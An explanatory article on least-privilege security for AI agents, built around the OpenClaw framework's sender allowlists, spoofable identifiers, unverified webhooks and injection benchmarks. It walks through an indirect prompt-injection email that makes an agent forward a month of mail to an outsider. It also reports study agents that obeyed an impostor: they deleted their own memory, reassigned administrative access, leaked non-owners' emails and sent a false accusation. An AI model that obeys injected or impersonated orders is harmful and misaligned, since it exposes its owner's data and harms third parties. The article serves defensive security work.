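# Least-privilege design for AI agents: limiting command sources, network exposure, control-panel access and accounts

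## What is least privilege, and why is it harder with an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should get only the access their task requires. A program that backs up one folder needs to read that folder and write to one backup disk. The rule therefore bars it from deleting the originals, reading the rest of the machine or contacting the internet. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set the rule down in 1975 as one of eight design principles for secure systems, and it has been a standard part of security teaching since. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule with a time limit, under which any extra right needed for an action should lapse once the action is complete.

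Least privilege limits the damage from mistakes and break-ins, though it does not prevent them. If the backup program has a bug, or an intruder takes it over, the damage can affect only one folder and one disk. Two other principles from the 1975 list support this rule. The system refuses access unless something permits it, and it checks every request, including those that resemble an earlier one. The usual tool for refusing by default is an allowlist, a list of the only things the system permits.

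An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its limits. Applying least privilege to an agent means deciding who may give it orders, which accounts and commands it may use, and what it may contact. Much of this is good practice on any server, but security engineers described the hard part decades before language models existed.

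### The confused deputy

A program can pass every access check and still do damage for someone who had no right to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write files there. Customers could also choose a file for debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

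The permission checks had worked correctly, because the compiler was writing to the billing file and had the right to do so, even though the customer did not. Hardy traced the fault to authority from two sources. The compiler held the customer's authority for the customer's files and its own for the statistics, and it had "no way to keep them apart". The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions.

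If the compiler refused every file in the system directory, it would reject some legitimate requests, but if it refused only the billing file, the directory's other sensitive files would remain exposed. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using, then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file has no token for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler.

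Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has. If the compiler had been able to write only to its statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But the customer could still have sent the debugging output to the statistics file, as Hardy reminded readers who hoped to manage without capabilities.

### OpenClaw and the path of a request

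OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent whose settings and flaws are unusually well documented. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". It became Clawd, or Clawdbot, in November 2025, then Moltbot in January 2026 after lawyers for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the resemblance. Steinberger announced the present name on the OpenClaw blog at the end of that month. By then the project had more than 100,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

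The software runs on a laptop or on a home or rented server, and works with models from several companies or a model on the owner's machine. Owners talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts more than twenty supported channels and describes a web browser that the agent controls. Early users had it send email, summarise inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Version 2.0 changed the installation process, browser interface and security features, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (September 2026).

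Consider an assistant of this kind on a rented server. It reads its owner's mail, keeps the owner's calendar and can run commands on the server. In the arrangement that OpenClaw's hosting guide describes, the server holds the agent's saved data and the owner connects from a laptop or phone. Suppose the owner sends it a chat message: move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week and let the clinic know. Going by OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation and the architecture that Suwansathit and colleagues mapped, the request takes roughly this path:

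1. The message reaches an adapter, a piece of code written for one chat service. The adapter looks for the sender on an allowlist, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it on.
2. The gateway, an always-running process that receives messages, calls the model and passes on its tool calls, puts the message in a queue. The software then assembles what the model will see: standing instructions, earlier conversation, the permitted tools, and "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs.
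3. The model, often on another company's servers, receives all of this as text. It returns either a reply or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the details to use with it. Here the first call might be a calendar search for Thursday.
4. OpenClaw's code carries out the call. It can read a file or fetch a web page within its own process. Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, go to a separate process that runs them either directly on the machine or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach.
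5. A calendar search goes to an outside account. The request carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to use an account or service, and the calendar service checks it.
6. The result joins the text in front of the model, and the cycle of model and tool repeats until the appointment has moved and the clinic has its email. The owner then gets a reply, and the server keeps a record of the conversation.

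In an agent, ordinary code checks the sender, carries out the tool call and checks the credential, and it can refuse at each of these points. But the model chooses the action, and Suwansathit and colleagues describe its output as a control signal. An attacker who cannot alter a conventional program's code has to find a bug in it, whereas anyone who can influence the text an agent's model reads may be able to make the agent run a shell command without exploiting a bug.

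The calendar service offers little protection against this, because the credential is valid no matter who caused the request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that the user who asked, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can all be separate parties. A valid credential proves which account is in use, but not that the account's owner wanted this particular action. Tymshare had the same problem, with a billing file instead of a mailbox.

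### What changes when a model chooses the actions

Least privilege depends on knowing what the task is. This is manageable for a phone app because the developer writes it for a fixed set of jobs and lists the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that with an agent, the reviewer has neither a fixed list of permissions nor a fixed program to inspect, because the user states a task in ordinary language and the model makes up the steps as it goes.

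One example is an agent in a web browser that is told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a site where programmers store code and track problems.) Once the user has given that instruction, the right permissions are easy to state. The agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read the issue but not write to it. If issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue, a good summary may require opening that one too, which nobody could have listed beforehand. Wiping the agent's memory and working out new permissions for each request would be safe, but the agent would lose the context that made it useful.

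Most owners will not write a permission list for every request, and many requests ("sort out my week") are too vague to yield one. The practical choices are a standing set of permissions broad enough for anything the owner might ask, or a system that determines which permissions each task needs. The model itself is poorly suited to enforcing permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a checker that refuses 99% of improper requests, where an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

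The largest change with an AI agent is that data can act as instructions. Prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction and departs from its operator's wishes. An attacker who can message the agent may send this text directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it somewhere the agent will later read, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

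In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train models to give them less weight, which makes attacks less likely to work. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that no full fix will ever exist.

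Forbidding agents to follow any instructions they find during a task would not work either, because they learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, and OpenClaw's skills are instructions that somebody else may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a useful instruction differs from a hostile one in where it came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents keep poor track of where instructions came from.

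David C says the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Stronger models resist manipulation better, and OpenClaw's security guide recommends them for any agent with tools. But it also tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, and to set up the system so that manipulation achieves little.

### What bounds the harm

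The harm that the assistant on the rented server can do is limited by who can direct it, what it can use, and where it can send data. For a stranger to steal the owner's mail, for example, the stranger has to get an instruction to the model, and the agent has to be able to read the mailbox and send the contents out. The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing.

Other harms, such as wiping the calendar, don't require a way to send data out. Some don't even require an attacker. If the model misreads "clear my Thursday" and deletes a month of appointments, sender rules and network limits wouldn't have prevented it, and only a limit on what the agent can use would have helped. The limits also overlap, since an email tool is both something the agent can use and a way for data to leave.

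With no limits set, the assistant's reach looks like this:

- Anyone who can message one of its chat accounts can direct it, as can anyone who reaches its control panel, the web page through which an operator configures and commands the agent. People who send the owner email may be able to as well. OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub* shows a setup in which each new email starts the agent and places the sender, subject and body in the model's input. Authors of web pages and attachments that the agent opens have a similar opportunity.
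- It can run any command, and read or change any file, that its user account on the server allows. Those files include its own conversation records and the credentials for its chat services and model. It can read the whole mailbox, including password-reset links for the owner's other accounts, and write to people in the owner's name. It can change the calendar, alter some of its own settings, and create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. If the owner has paired a laptop with it, it may be able to run commands there too.
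- It can send data to any internet address, email recipient or chat contact. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives whatever text the agent puts in front of it.

A new copy of OpenClaw is more restricted than this in some respects. On a regular installation, according to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation, the gateway accepts connections only on loopback, a network address reachable only by programs on the same machine. Most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Container images, ready-made packages for running the software, listen beyond loopback by default.

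The defaults for what the agent can use are much looser. According to the security guide as of May 2026, the agent ran commands on the host machine without asking for approval, and the sandbox was off until the operator turned it on. The developers describe the missing approval step as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator. Without that step, much of the protection depends on controlling who can message the agent, but the guide warns that injection can arrive through emails, web pages and documents even when only the owner can message it.

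## How does an agent know whose orders to follow?

OpenClaw's chat adapters check who sent a message before passing it to the model, and drop any message that the operator's rules don't allow. Because a dropped message can't influence the model, these rules are more dependable than telling the model whom to obey, provided that the code identifies the sender correctly. In early 2026, OpenClaw's code often misidentified senders.

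### Who may start the agent

A sender is any person or program whose message can start the agent working. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* sets out four policies for direct messages:

| Policy | What happens when somebody sends a direct message |
| --- | --- |
| Pairing (the default) | An unknown sender gets a code, and OpenClaw ignores them until the owner approves |
| Allowlist | OpenClaw blocks unknown senders and offers no code |
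| Open | Anyone can start the agent |
| Disabled | OpenClaw ignores every direct message |

Suppose the receptionist at the dental clinic messages the assistant on WhatsApp to confirm the new appointment. The adapter doesn't recognise the account, so it replies with a pairing code. ClawCentral's *Pairing*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, describes the code as eight characters long, with no easily confused characters such as 0 and O. The owner approves the request by entering the code on the server. OpenClaw then adds the receptionist's account to a stored allowlist, and later messages from that account reach the assistant without another code.

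The code expires after an hour, and sending another message before then doesn't produce a new one. OpenClaw also holds no more than three pending requests per channel, which keeps strangers from overwhelming the owner with requests. But the code only ties the request to a chat account and doesn't show who is using that account, so the owner should get the code from the receptionist by phone or in person before approving anything. The approval stays on file after the appointment is over, so pairing doesn't meet the stricter form of least privilege, in which a right lapses once the job is done.

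An operator who wants the open policy must also put an asterisk, meaning "everyone", in the channel's allowlist. The extra step makes it harder to open an agent to the public by accident.

Group chats need more rules because the operator must decide which groups the agent will answer in and which members may trigger it. OpenClaw can keep an allowlist for groups and another for senders. It can also require a mention, so that the agent responds only when somebody uses its name. The code checks the group rules before it looks for a mention. A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't bypass the sender allowlist if there is one.

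OpenClaw's developers advise operators to decide who can start the agent in a group based on the group's membership. A private room of trusted family or colleagues can reasonably let any member start it, while a room that strangers can join should have a list of approved senders or require a mention. The list is the stronger precaution, because a mention requirement keeps the agent from joining in uninvited but doesn't stop a stranger from typing its name.

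### Starting the agent, commanding it and being read by it

An operator can let someone chat with an agent without letting them administer it. OpenClaw has slash commands, messages such as "/approve" that its code treats as direct commands. "/approve" answers a pending request to run something on the machine, so an operator may well want to keep it from people who should only ask about the calendar. The operator can write a separate list of people who may use commands, or let command rights follow the ordinary allowlist and pairing approvals, in which case a receptionist approved to chat could also issue commands.

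This matters most on a public channel. The open policy requires an asterisk in the channel's allowlist, which effectively opens commands to everyone there too. An operator who opens an agent to the public should therefore write a separate command list at the same time.

OpenClaw's code has applied these rules unevenly. According to OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, the list of who may give commands could accept a conversation's ID in place of a person's. An operator who put a Discord channel on the list had in effect authorised everyone in it. Release 2026.2.23 fixed this by limiting the list to senders. GitLab's advisory database includes a related flaw in how OpenClaw handled Slack. When direct messages were open, anyone who could message the agent could run privileged commands, even if the operator had restricted commands to fewer people.

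Similar mistakes affected requests that arrived by less common routes. Telegram messages can carry buttons, and in GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) the code could mark a person who pressed one as authorised before checking the command list. OpenClaw also reserves some tools for the owner, including the one that creates scheduled jobs. The code that passed on transcribed speech from Discord voice channels didn't specify whether the speaker was the owner, and the code that received it assumed they were. Mondoo's *GHSA-wpg9-4g4v-f9rc* records that other people in the voice channel could therefore reach the owner's tools in release 2026.3.1. Under the 1975 design principle of refusing by default, the code would have denied access to those tools unless the speaker was identified as the owner.

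Text from someone who has no right to start or command the agent can still reach the model. Suppose the owner replies to a stranger's message in a group chat and asks the agent to deal with it. The owner passes the sender check, and the model receives the stranger's text as a quotation. Thread history and forwarded messages can also bring in other people's words.

OpenClaw has a separate setting for this surrounding text. By default, the model receives all of it. A stricter option removes text from anyone who is not on the active allowlist, and another does the same but keeps a message that the sender has explicitly quoted. The developers don't count it as a vulnerability when the model only sees an unapproved person's words; anyone reporting one has to show that those words got past an actual boundary. This is defensible because an agent that reads email or web pages will receive strangers'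 text anyway, including any orders hidden in it. But under the default setting, people who can't start the agent because they aren't on the allowlist can still influence it through what they write.

### Several people, one agent

OpenClaw stores each conversation as a session and loads it before calling the model. By default, all direct messages go into one main session, so an owner can begin a task on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram. If the owner's partner can also message the agent, both people's messages go into that session, and the model may answer one of them using something the other told it. Operators can instead give each sender on each channel a separate session, which OpenClaw's developers recommend for any shared inbox.

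Separate sessions help with privacy, but they don't give people different permissions. OpenClaw's security guide describes session labels as "routing selectors, not authorization tokens". A label determines which conversation the software loads, but knowing the label doesn't prove that someone has a right to access that conversation.

Two flaws listed in GitLab's database allowed messages to reach the wrong session or lose their origin. In the first, an entry point for automated events accepted a session label supplied from outside, so anyone with the token for that entry point could put messages into any session they chose. In the second, OpenClaw stored messages sent from one session to another as though a user had written them. It kept no record of where they came from, so the model could mistake them for direct instructions from the user.

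Suppose a small company adds one agent to its Slack workspace and connects it to the finance manager's mailbox. An intern has no password for the mailbox but can ask the agent to search it. The mail service receives a valid credential and returns the results, so the agent is again a confused deputy. Giving the intern a separate session doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses the same mailbox connection in every session. OpenClaw's guide says of the people allowed to message such an agent that "each of them can steer that same permission set".

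The remedy is to run separate agents for people who don't fully trust one another. OpenClaw's developers recommend a separate gateway and separate credentials for each trust boundary, a line across which requests must be checked because the sender isn't fully trusted. Ideally, each gateway also has its own machine, or at least its own operating system user account. The developers accept a shared agent for a single team if it does only business work, runs on a dedicated machine and never signs in to personal accounts.

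A team can share an agent safely only if every member is allowed to see and do everything the agent can. This condition is hard to meet for a company-wide assistant, and meeting it usually requires giving the agent less access. Separate sessions for each person can make a shared agent look safer than it is, because each user seems to have a private assistant.

### Names that anyone can take

An allowlist is only as reliable as the identifiers it contains. Chat services generally give each account a permanent ID, often a long number, and also let the user choose a display name or username. Names are easier to recognise, but they can change.

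Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in which OpenClaw's allowlists could be bypassed because they relied on changeable names. These were among 35 chat-adapter advisories in a set of 190 gathered by February 2026. By April there were 119 chat-adapter advisories, but the breakdown by cause covers only the original 35.

OpenClaw made this mistake with Nextcloud Talk, the chat service in the Nextcloud collaboration software. Each Nextcloud Talk message includes the sender's permanent account ID and a display name that the sender can edit at any time. OpenClaw accepted a message if either one matched an entry on the operator's allowlist. If an operator listed "alice", meaning the account with that ID, any other user of the same Nextcloud system could pass the check by changing their display name to "alice", which required no special rights.

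The developers had deliberately allowed matching by display name as a convenience. Their automated tests confirmed that it worked, but none checked whether it was safe. The fix stopped passing the display name to the checking function, leaving only the ID to compare. It also removed "name" from the match types the function can report, so the programming tools will flag any other code that still expects a name match.

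OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the Nextcloud flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected only operators who had installed the optional Nextcloud plugin, and version 2026.2.6 of the plugin fixed it.

On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted either a user's permanent account number or their username, such as @alice, which can change. Only one account can hold a username at a time, so a stranger couldn't copy Alice's. But if Alice gave it up, the next person to claim it would inherit her access to the agent. An attacker would have to wait for that to happen, which probably explains why OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) rates the flaw only medium in severity.

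Since release 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has accepted only numeric IDs on Telegram allowlists. The developers reversed an existing test of username matching, so it now passes only if the code blocks the message. Removing usernames would have locked out people whom operators had approved, so the developers added a repair command that looks up each username and replaces it with the account's number. The command looks up the current holder of the username, so if a contact has given it up, the repair could make the new holder's access permanent. Operators should therefore check the results against people they know.

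Suwansathit and colleagues blame the repeated mistake on how OpenClaw was built. Programmers wrote the 15 adapters separately, with no shared code for identifying senders, and had to choose which field to trust in each one. The researchers argue that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 bypasses.

The figure of 13 may be slightly too high. The study includes an iMessage advisory among them, but GitLab's database describes an iMessage allowlist flaw in which people whom the owner had approved for direct messages also counted as approved in group chats. If the two are the same advisory, at least one of the 13 had nothing to do with changeable names, and a shared function for choosing the right identifier wouldn't have caught it.

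The same mistake kept appearing after the February fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026), published on 12 June, describes Slack allowlists that relied on changeable display names until release 2026.5.3. Four days later, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), which describes the same problem on Discord, fixed in release 2026.5.7. One of the February advisories had already covered name matching on Discord.

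Operators can still turn on name matching for several services, including Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The setting is called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching", and OpenClaw's security audit warns about settings of this kind. Name matching is convenient because operators can't easily tell who is on a list of long numbers. Displaying the names beside the numbers but comparing only the numbers would be just as convenient and safer.

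### Forged deliveries

An agent can't rely on a permanent ID if an attacker can forge the message that contains it. Some adapters ask the chat service for new messages. Others wait for a webhook, a request that the chat service sends to a web address on the operator's machine whenever something happens. If that address is reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can send requests there, so the adapter has to verify that each one came from the chat service.

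A common way to check that a request came from the chat service uses a secret known only to the service and the operator. The service computes a short code, called a signature, from the secret and the contents of the request, and sends the signature with the request. The adapter repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. Someone without the secret can't produce the right signature, and altering the request makes its signature invalid.

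Ten of the 35 advisories in the earlier set concerned failures to verify webhooks. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the code often skipped the check on purpose, making exceptions for requests that appeared to come from the same machine or through an intermediary. The fixes removed these exceptions so that every request is verified. Another 12 advisories concerned adapters that leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent.

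A forged Telegram message can get past an otherwise sound allowlist. Telegram can include a secret token with each webhook request. If an operator had turned on webhooks without setting that secret, OpenClaw could accept requests without checking where they came from, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25474 Detail*. An outsider who could reach the webhook address could then send a message with the owner's numeric ID, and the allowlist would let it through because the ID matched.

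OSV's *GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv* (2026) scores the flaw as high as 9.8 out of 10, but it could affect only installations whose operators had configured Telegram webhooks, which OpenClaw doesn't use by default. Release 2026.2.1 fixed it.

Other adapters made different exceptions. BlueBubbles, an optional way to connect to iMessage, didn't check the password on requests from the same machine. Many operators put a reverse proxy, a program that relays outside connections, in front of the gateway. When the proxy runs on the same machine, requests from the internet appear to come from that machine, so BlueBubbles accepted those without checking the password too. An optional plugin for phone calls accepted unsigned requests if the operator hadn't supplied the key to verify requests from Telnyx, a telephone service. It would have been safer to refuse all webhooks until the operator supplied the key.

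The same plugin could skip verification for Twilio, another telephone service, if the operator enabled an option for compatibility with a free tunnelling tool. OpenClaw's documentation had called this option "less secure", but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that it should have been called incorrect. Their objection is fair, because "less secure" suggests that some protection remains, while an adapter that doesn't verify signatures can't distinguish a real caller's request from a forged one.

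### When the model has to check

All of these flaws were in code, and programmers could fix them by correcting a comparison or deleting an exception. It is harder to fix a system in which the model has to work out who is giving the orders.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week laboratory test of live OpenClaw agents. Some agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each ran on a separate virtual machine with its own memory, email account and Discord access. The agents had unrestricted shell access, and some had administrator rights. Each agent had a designated owner, but other people could message it too. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

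The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. Mira and Doug listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them, and generally refused only when a request looked openly suspicious. When a researcher told Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails, Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. The researcher then asked for the contents, and Ash supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

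The agents' refusals were inconsistent. One researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, though both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. On another occasion, Doug declined to arrange a meeting with the owner but disclosed the owner's private email address.

The impersonation test offers the clearest comparison between an agent's own identity check and one made by code. After Ash had refused a researcher's requests for sensitive information, the researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the researcher's permanent user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the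 name and the tone of the messages. It then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and instructions, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative access.

Discord user IDs are permanent and the same in every channel, so the ID that exposed the impostor in one conversation was also available in the other, where the model didn't use it. Code that checks a sender's ID against a list returns the same result in every channel, however friendly the message. If Ash's private messages had been limited to Chris's numeric ID, the adapter would have dropped the impostor's first private message. The list would have had to match on IDs alone, because an allowlist that accepted display names, as some of OpenClaw's did, would also have accepted the impostor.

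After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to get Ash to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person. Within minutes, several of the study's participants wrote to ask about the message.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how often they do. Several researchers had tried the owner impersonation without success before one found a way through. The agents also resisted other attacks, and one refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake system commands and administrator tags. A newer model might well do better on the same tests. Still, the study shows that a model can apply the right check in one conversation and omit it in the next, which is a serious weakness when an attacker can start as many conversations as they like.

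Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of what they call a stakeholder model, a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. OpenClaw's instructions tell the model who its owner is, but the model has no way to verify this. The agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". The researchers suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the agent's instructions so that the model can recognise the owner in any channel. This would probably have helped Ash, but it would still rely on the model to compare the IDs.

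Sender checks in code can also fail, because they verify the account and not the person using it. If a thief takes over the owner's Discord account, the numeric ID is correct and every check passes. The study tested a similar case, in which a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to believe the email, but they confirmed their view by asking that same Discord account, which an impostor would also have vouched for. An operator who wants protection against a stolen account needs a way to prove their identity that doesn't depend on that account.

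A model can still be useful as an extra check because it may catch a strange request from an approved sender, which an allowlist can't do. But it is dangerous for code to rely on the model for a fact that the software already records. OpenClaw's Discord tools can suspend or ban members of a server, and the code checked whether the person asking had permission. However, according to OSV's *GHSA-wh94-p5m6-mr7j* (2026), it took that person's identity from the details of the tool call, which the model fills in. A user without moderation rights could therefore have a request treated as somebody else's. Since release 2026.2.18, the code has taken the identity from the software's own record of who sent the message.

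## Can an outsider give orders through what the agent reads?

Yes, an outsider can do this even if the sender list is perfect. The list covers only people who message the agent, but the agent also reads emails, web pages and documents written by people who aren't on it.

Suppose a stranger emails the assistant's owner, posing as the dental clinic. The visible text confirms the new appointment. Below it, in lettering too pale to notice, is a request to forward the last month of mail to an outside address. The owner asks the assistant over WhatsApp to summarise the email. If the attack works, this is what happens:

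1. The WhatsApp adapter finds the owner's account on the allowlist and accepts the message.
2. The model calls the mail tool to fetch the email. The mail service checks the credential, which is valid, and returns all the text, including the part the owner can't see.
3. OpenClaw adds the email to the model's input, which already contains the owner's request. The model treats the stranger's hidden text as a further instruction.
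4. The model calls the mail tool to find last month's messages, then again to send them. OpenClaw's code carries out both calls, because an approved person started the conversation and the agent has permission to read and send mail.
5. The model replies with an accurate summary of the appointment, and the owner notices nothing wrong.

Anthropic gives a similar example in its September 2026 system card, or test report, for the model Claude Fable 5.1, and points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every agent that summarises it. In the Gmail setup described earlier, each new email starts the agent, so the owner doesn't have to ask for a summary either. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that a flaw called EchoLeak exposed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to data theft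 with no action by the user.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside text and labels it as external. It also removes special strings that some self-hosted models use to separate the operator's instructions from other text. Otherwise, an attacker could put those strings in an email to make part of it look like an instruction from the operator. The model can still ignore the label, though. OpenClaw's developers don't usually treat a successful injection as a flaw in itself, so operators shouldn't wait for a patch that stops the attack above.

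### How often models give way

Until late 2025, researchers often tested a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence first and design an attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, including filters that look for injected text and models trained to ignore it. The methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

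The paper changed what counts as a convincing test. Anthropic cites it in the Fable 5.1 card when warning that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance. The card also includes tests with attackers that learn. Many of the tests use attacks or software from Gray Swan, an outside security company. In each scenario, the agent encounters planted text meant to divert it from its task.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Where the attacks came from | Attacker succeeded at least once | With Anthropic's injection defences |
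| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | A fixed set from public competitions | 1.0% of the time | Not part of the test |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | A fixed set developed against an older model | 10 scenarios | None |
| Controlling a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | An attacker optimised on the same scenarios | 2 scenarios | 2 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | An attacker trained on the same scenarios | 31 scenarios | 18 scenarios |
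| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | 200 | A stronger attacker, trained for longer | 38 scenarios | 36 scenarios |

The injection defences are mainly probes, which inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The browsing test also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The two coding tests show how much a result depends on the attacker. Against Claude Opus 5 without the probes, in the same 40 scenarios, the first attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. The first figure alone would have made Opus 5 look fairly safe.

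VentureBeat reported an even more reassuring coding result from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which none of 200 attempts succeeded. That was a different model in a constrained environment, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the September tests suggest that a score of zero depends partly on the attacker.

Even the September tests were not fully adaptive. Gray Swan trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. An attacker who could practise against Fable 5.1 and its probes might do better.

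Fable 5.1 itself may be more resistant than the table suggests. When a request looks related to hacking, a safety filter can send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. All the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. However, Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the filter let through, which may have been easier to resist. Operators are also exposed to the combined result, since the filter is part of the product.

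Other developers' models did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of them, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Gray Swan built the benchmark with model developers and with government AI safety bodies in Britain and the United States. Anthropic leaves out models that attackers targeted in the recent competitions, because those attacks would be unusually well suited to them.

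OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic published its card. The German IT company ctsd, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model had an 8.5% failure rate on indirect injection, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also scored 4.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts, so the Astra figure probably comes from the same test. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. For another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports the same 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. The indirect figure matters most for an agent that reads its owner's email.

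Resistance appears to be improving. In the February card, an attacker with 200 attempts at an agent controlling a computer's screen got through 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a similar test of Fable 5.1 in September, attacks succeeded in two of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but it also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

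OpenClaw's advice to use the strongest available model for an agent with tools is reasonable, but a more capable model doesn't always resist injection better. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, a far lower rate than against Opus 5, which is from a higher tier of Anthropic's range. Operators therefore have reason to compare models' injection results as well as their general ability.

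### Why the number of attempts matters

A low failure rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, 200 attempts give the attacker about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If Sol's 2.87% failure rate applied to each independent attempt, 24 emails would give the attacker about a 50% chance.

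In practice, attempts are not independent. Against the older Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeating similar attacks on the harder ones achieves little. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

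This also explains why a filter can help less than the drop in the success rate per attempt suggests. In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of them, compared with 38 without the probes.

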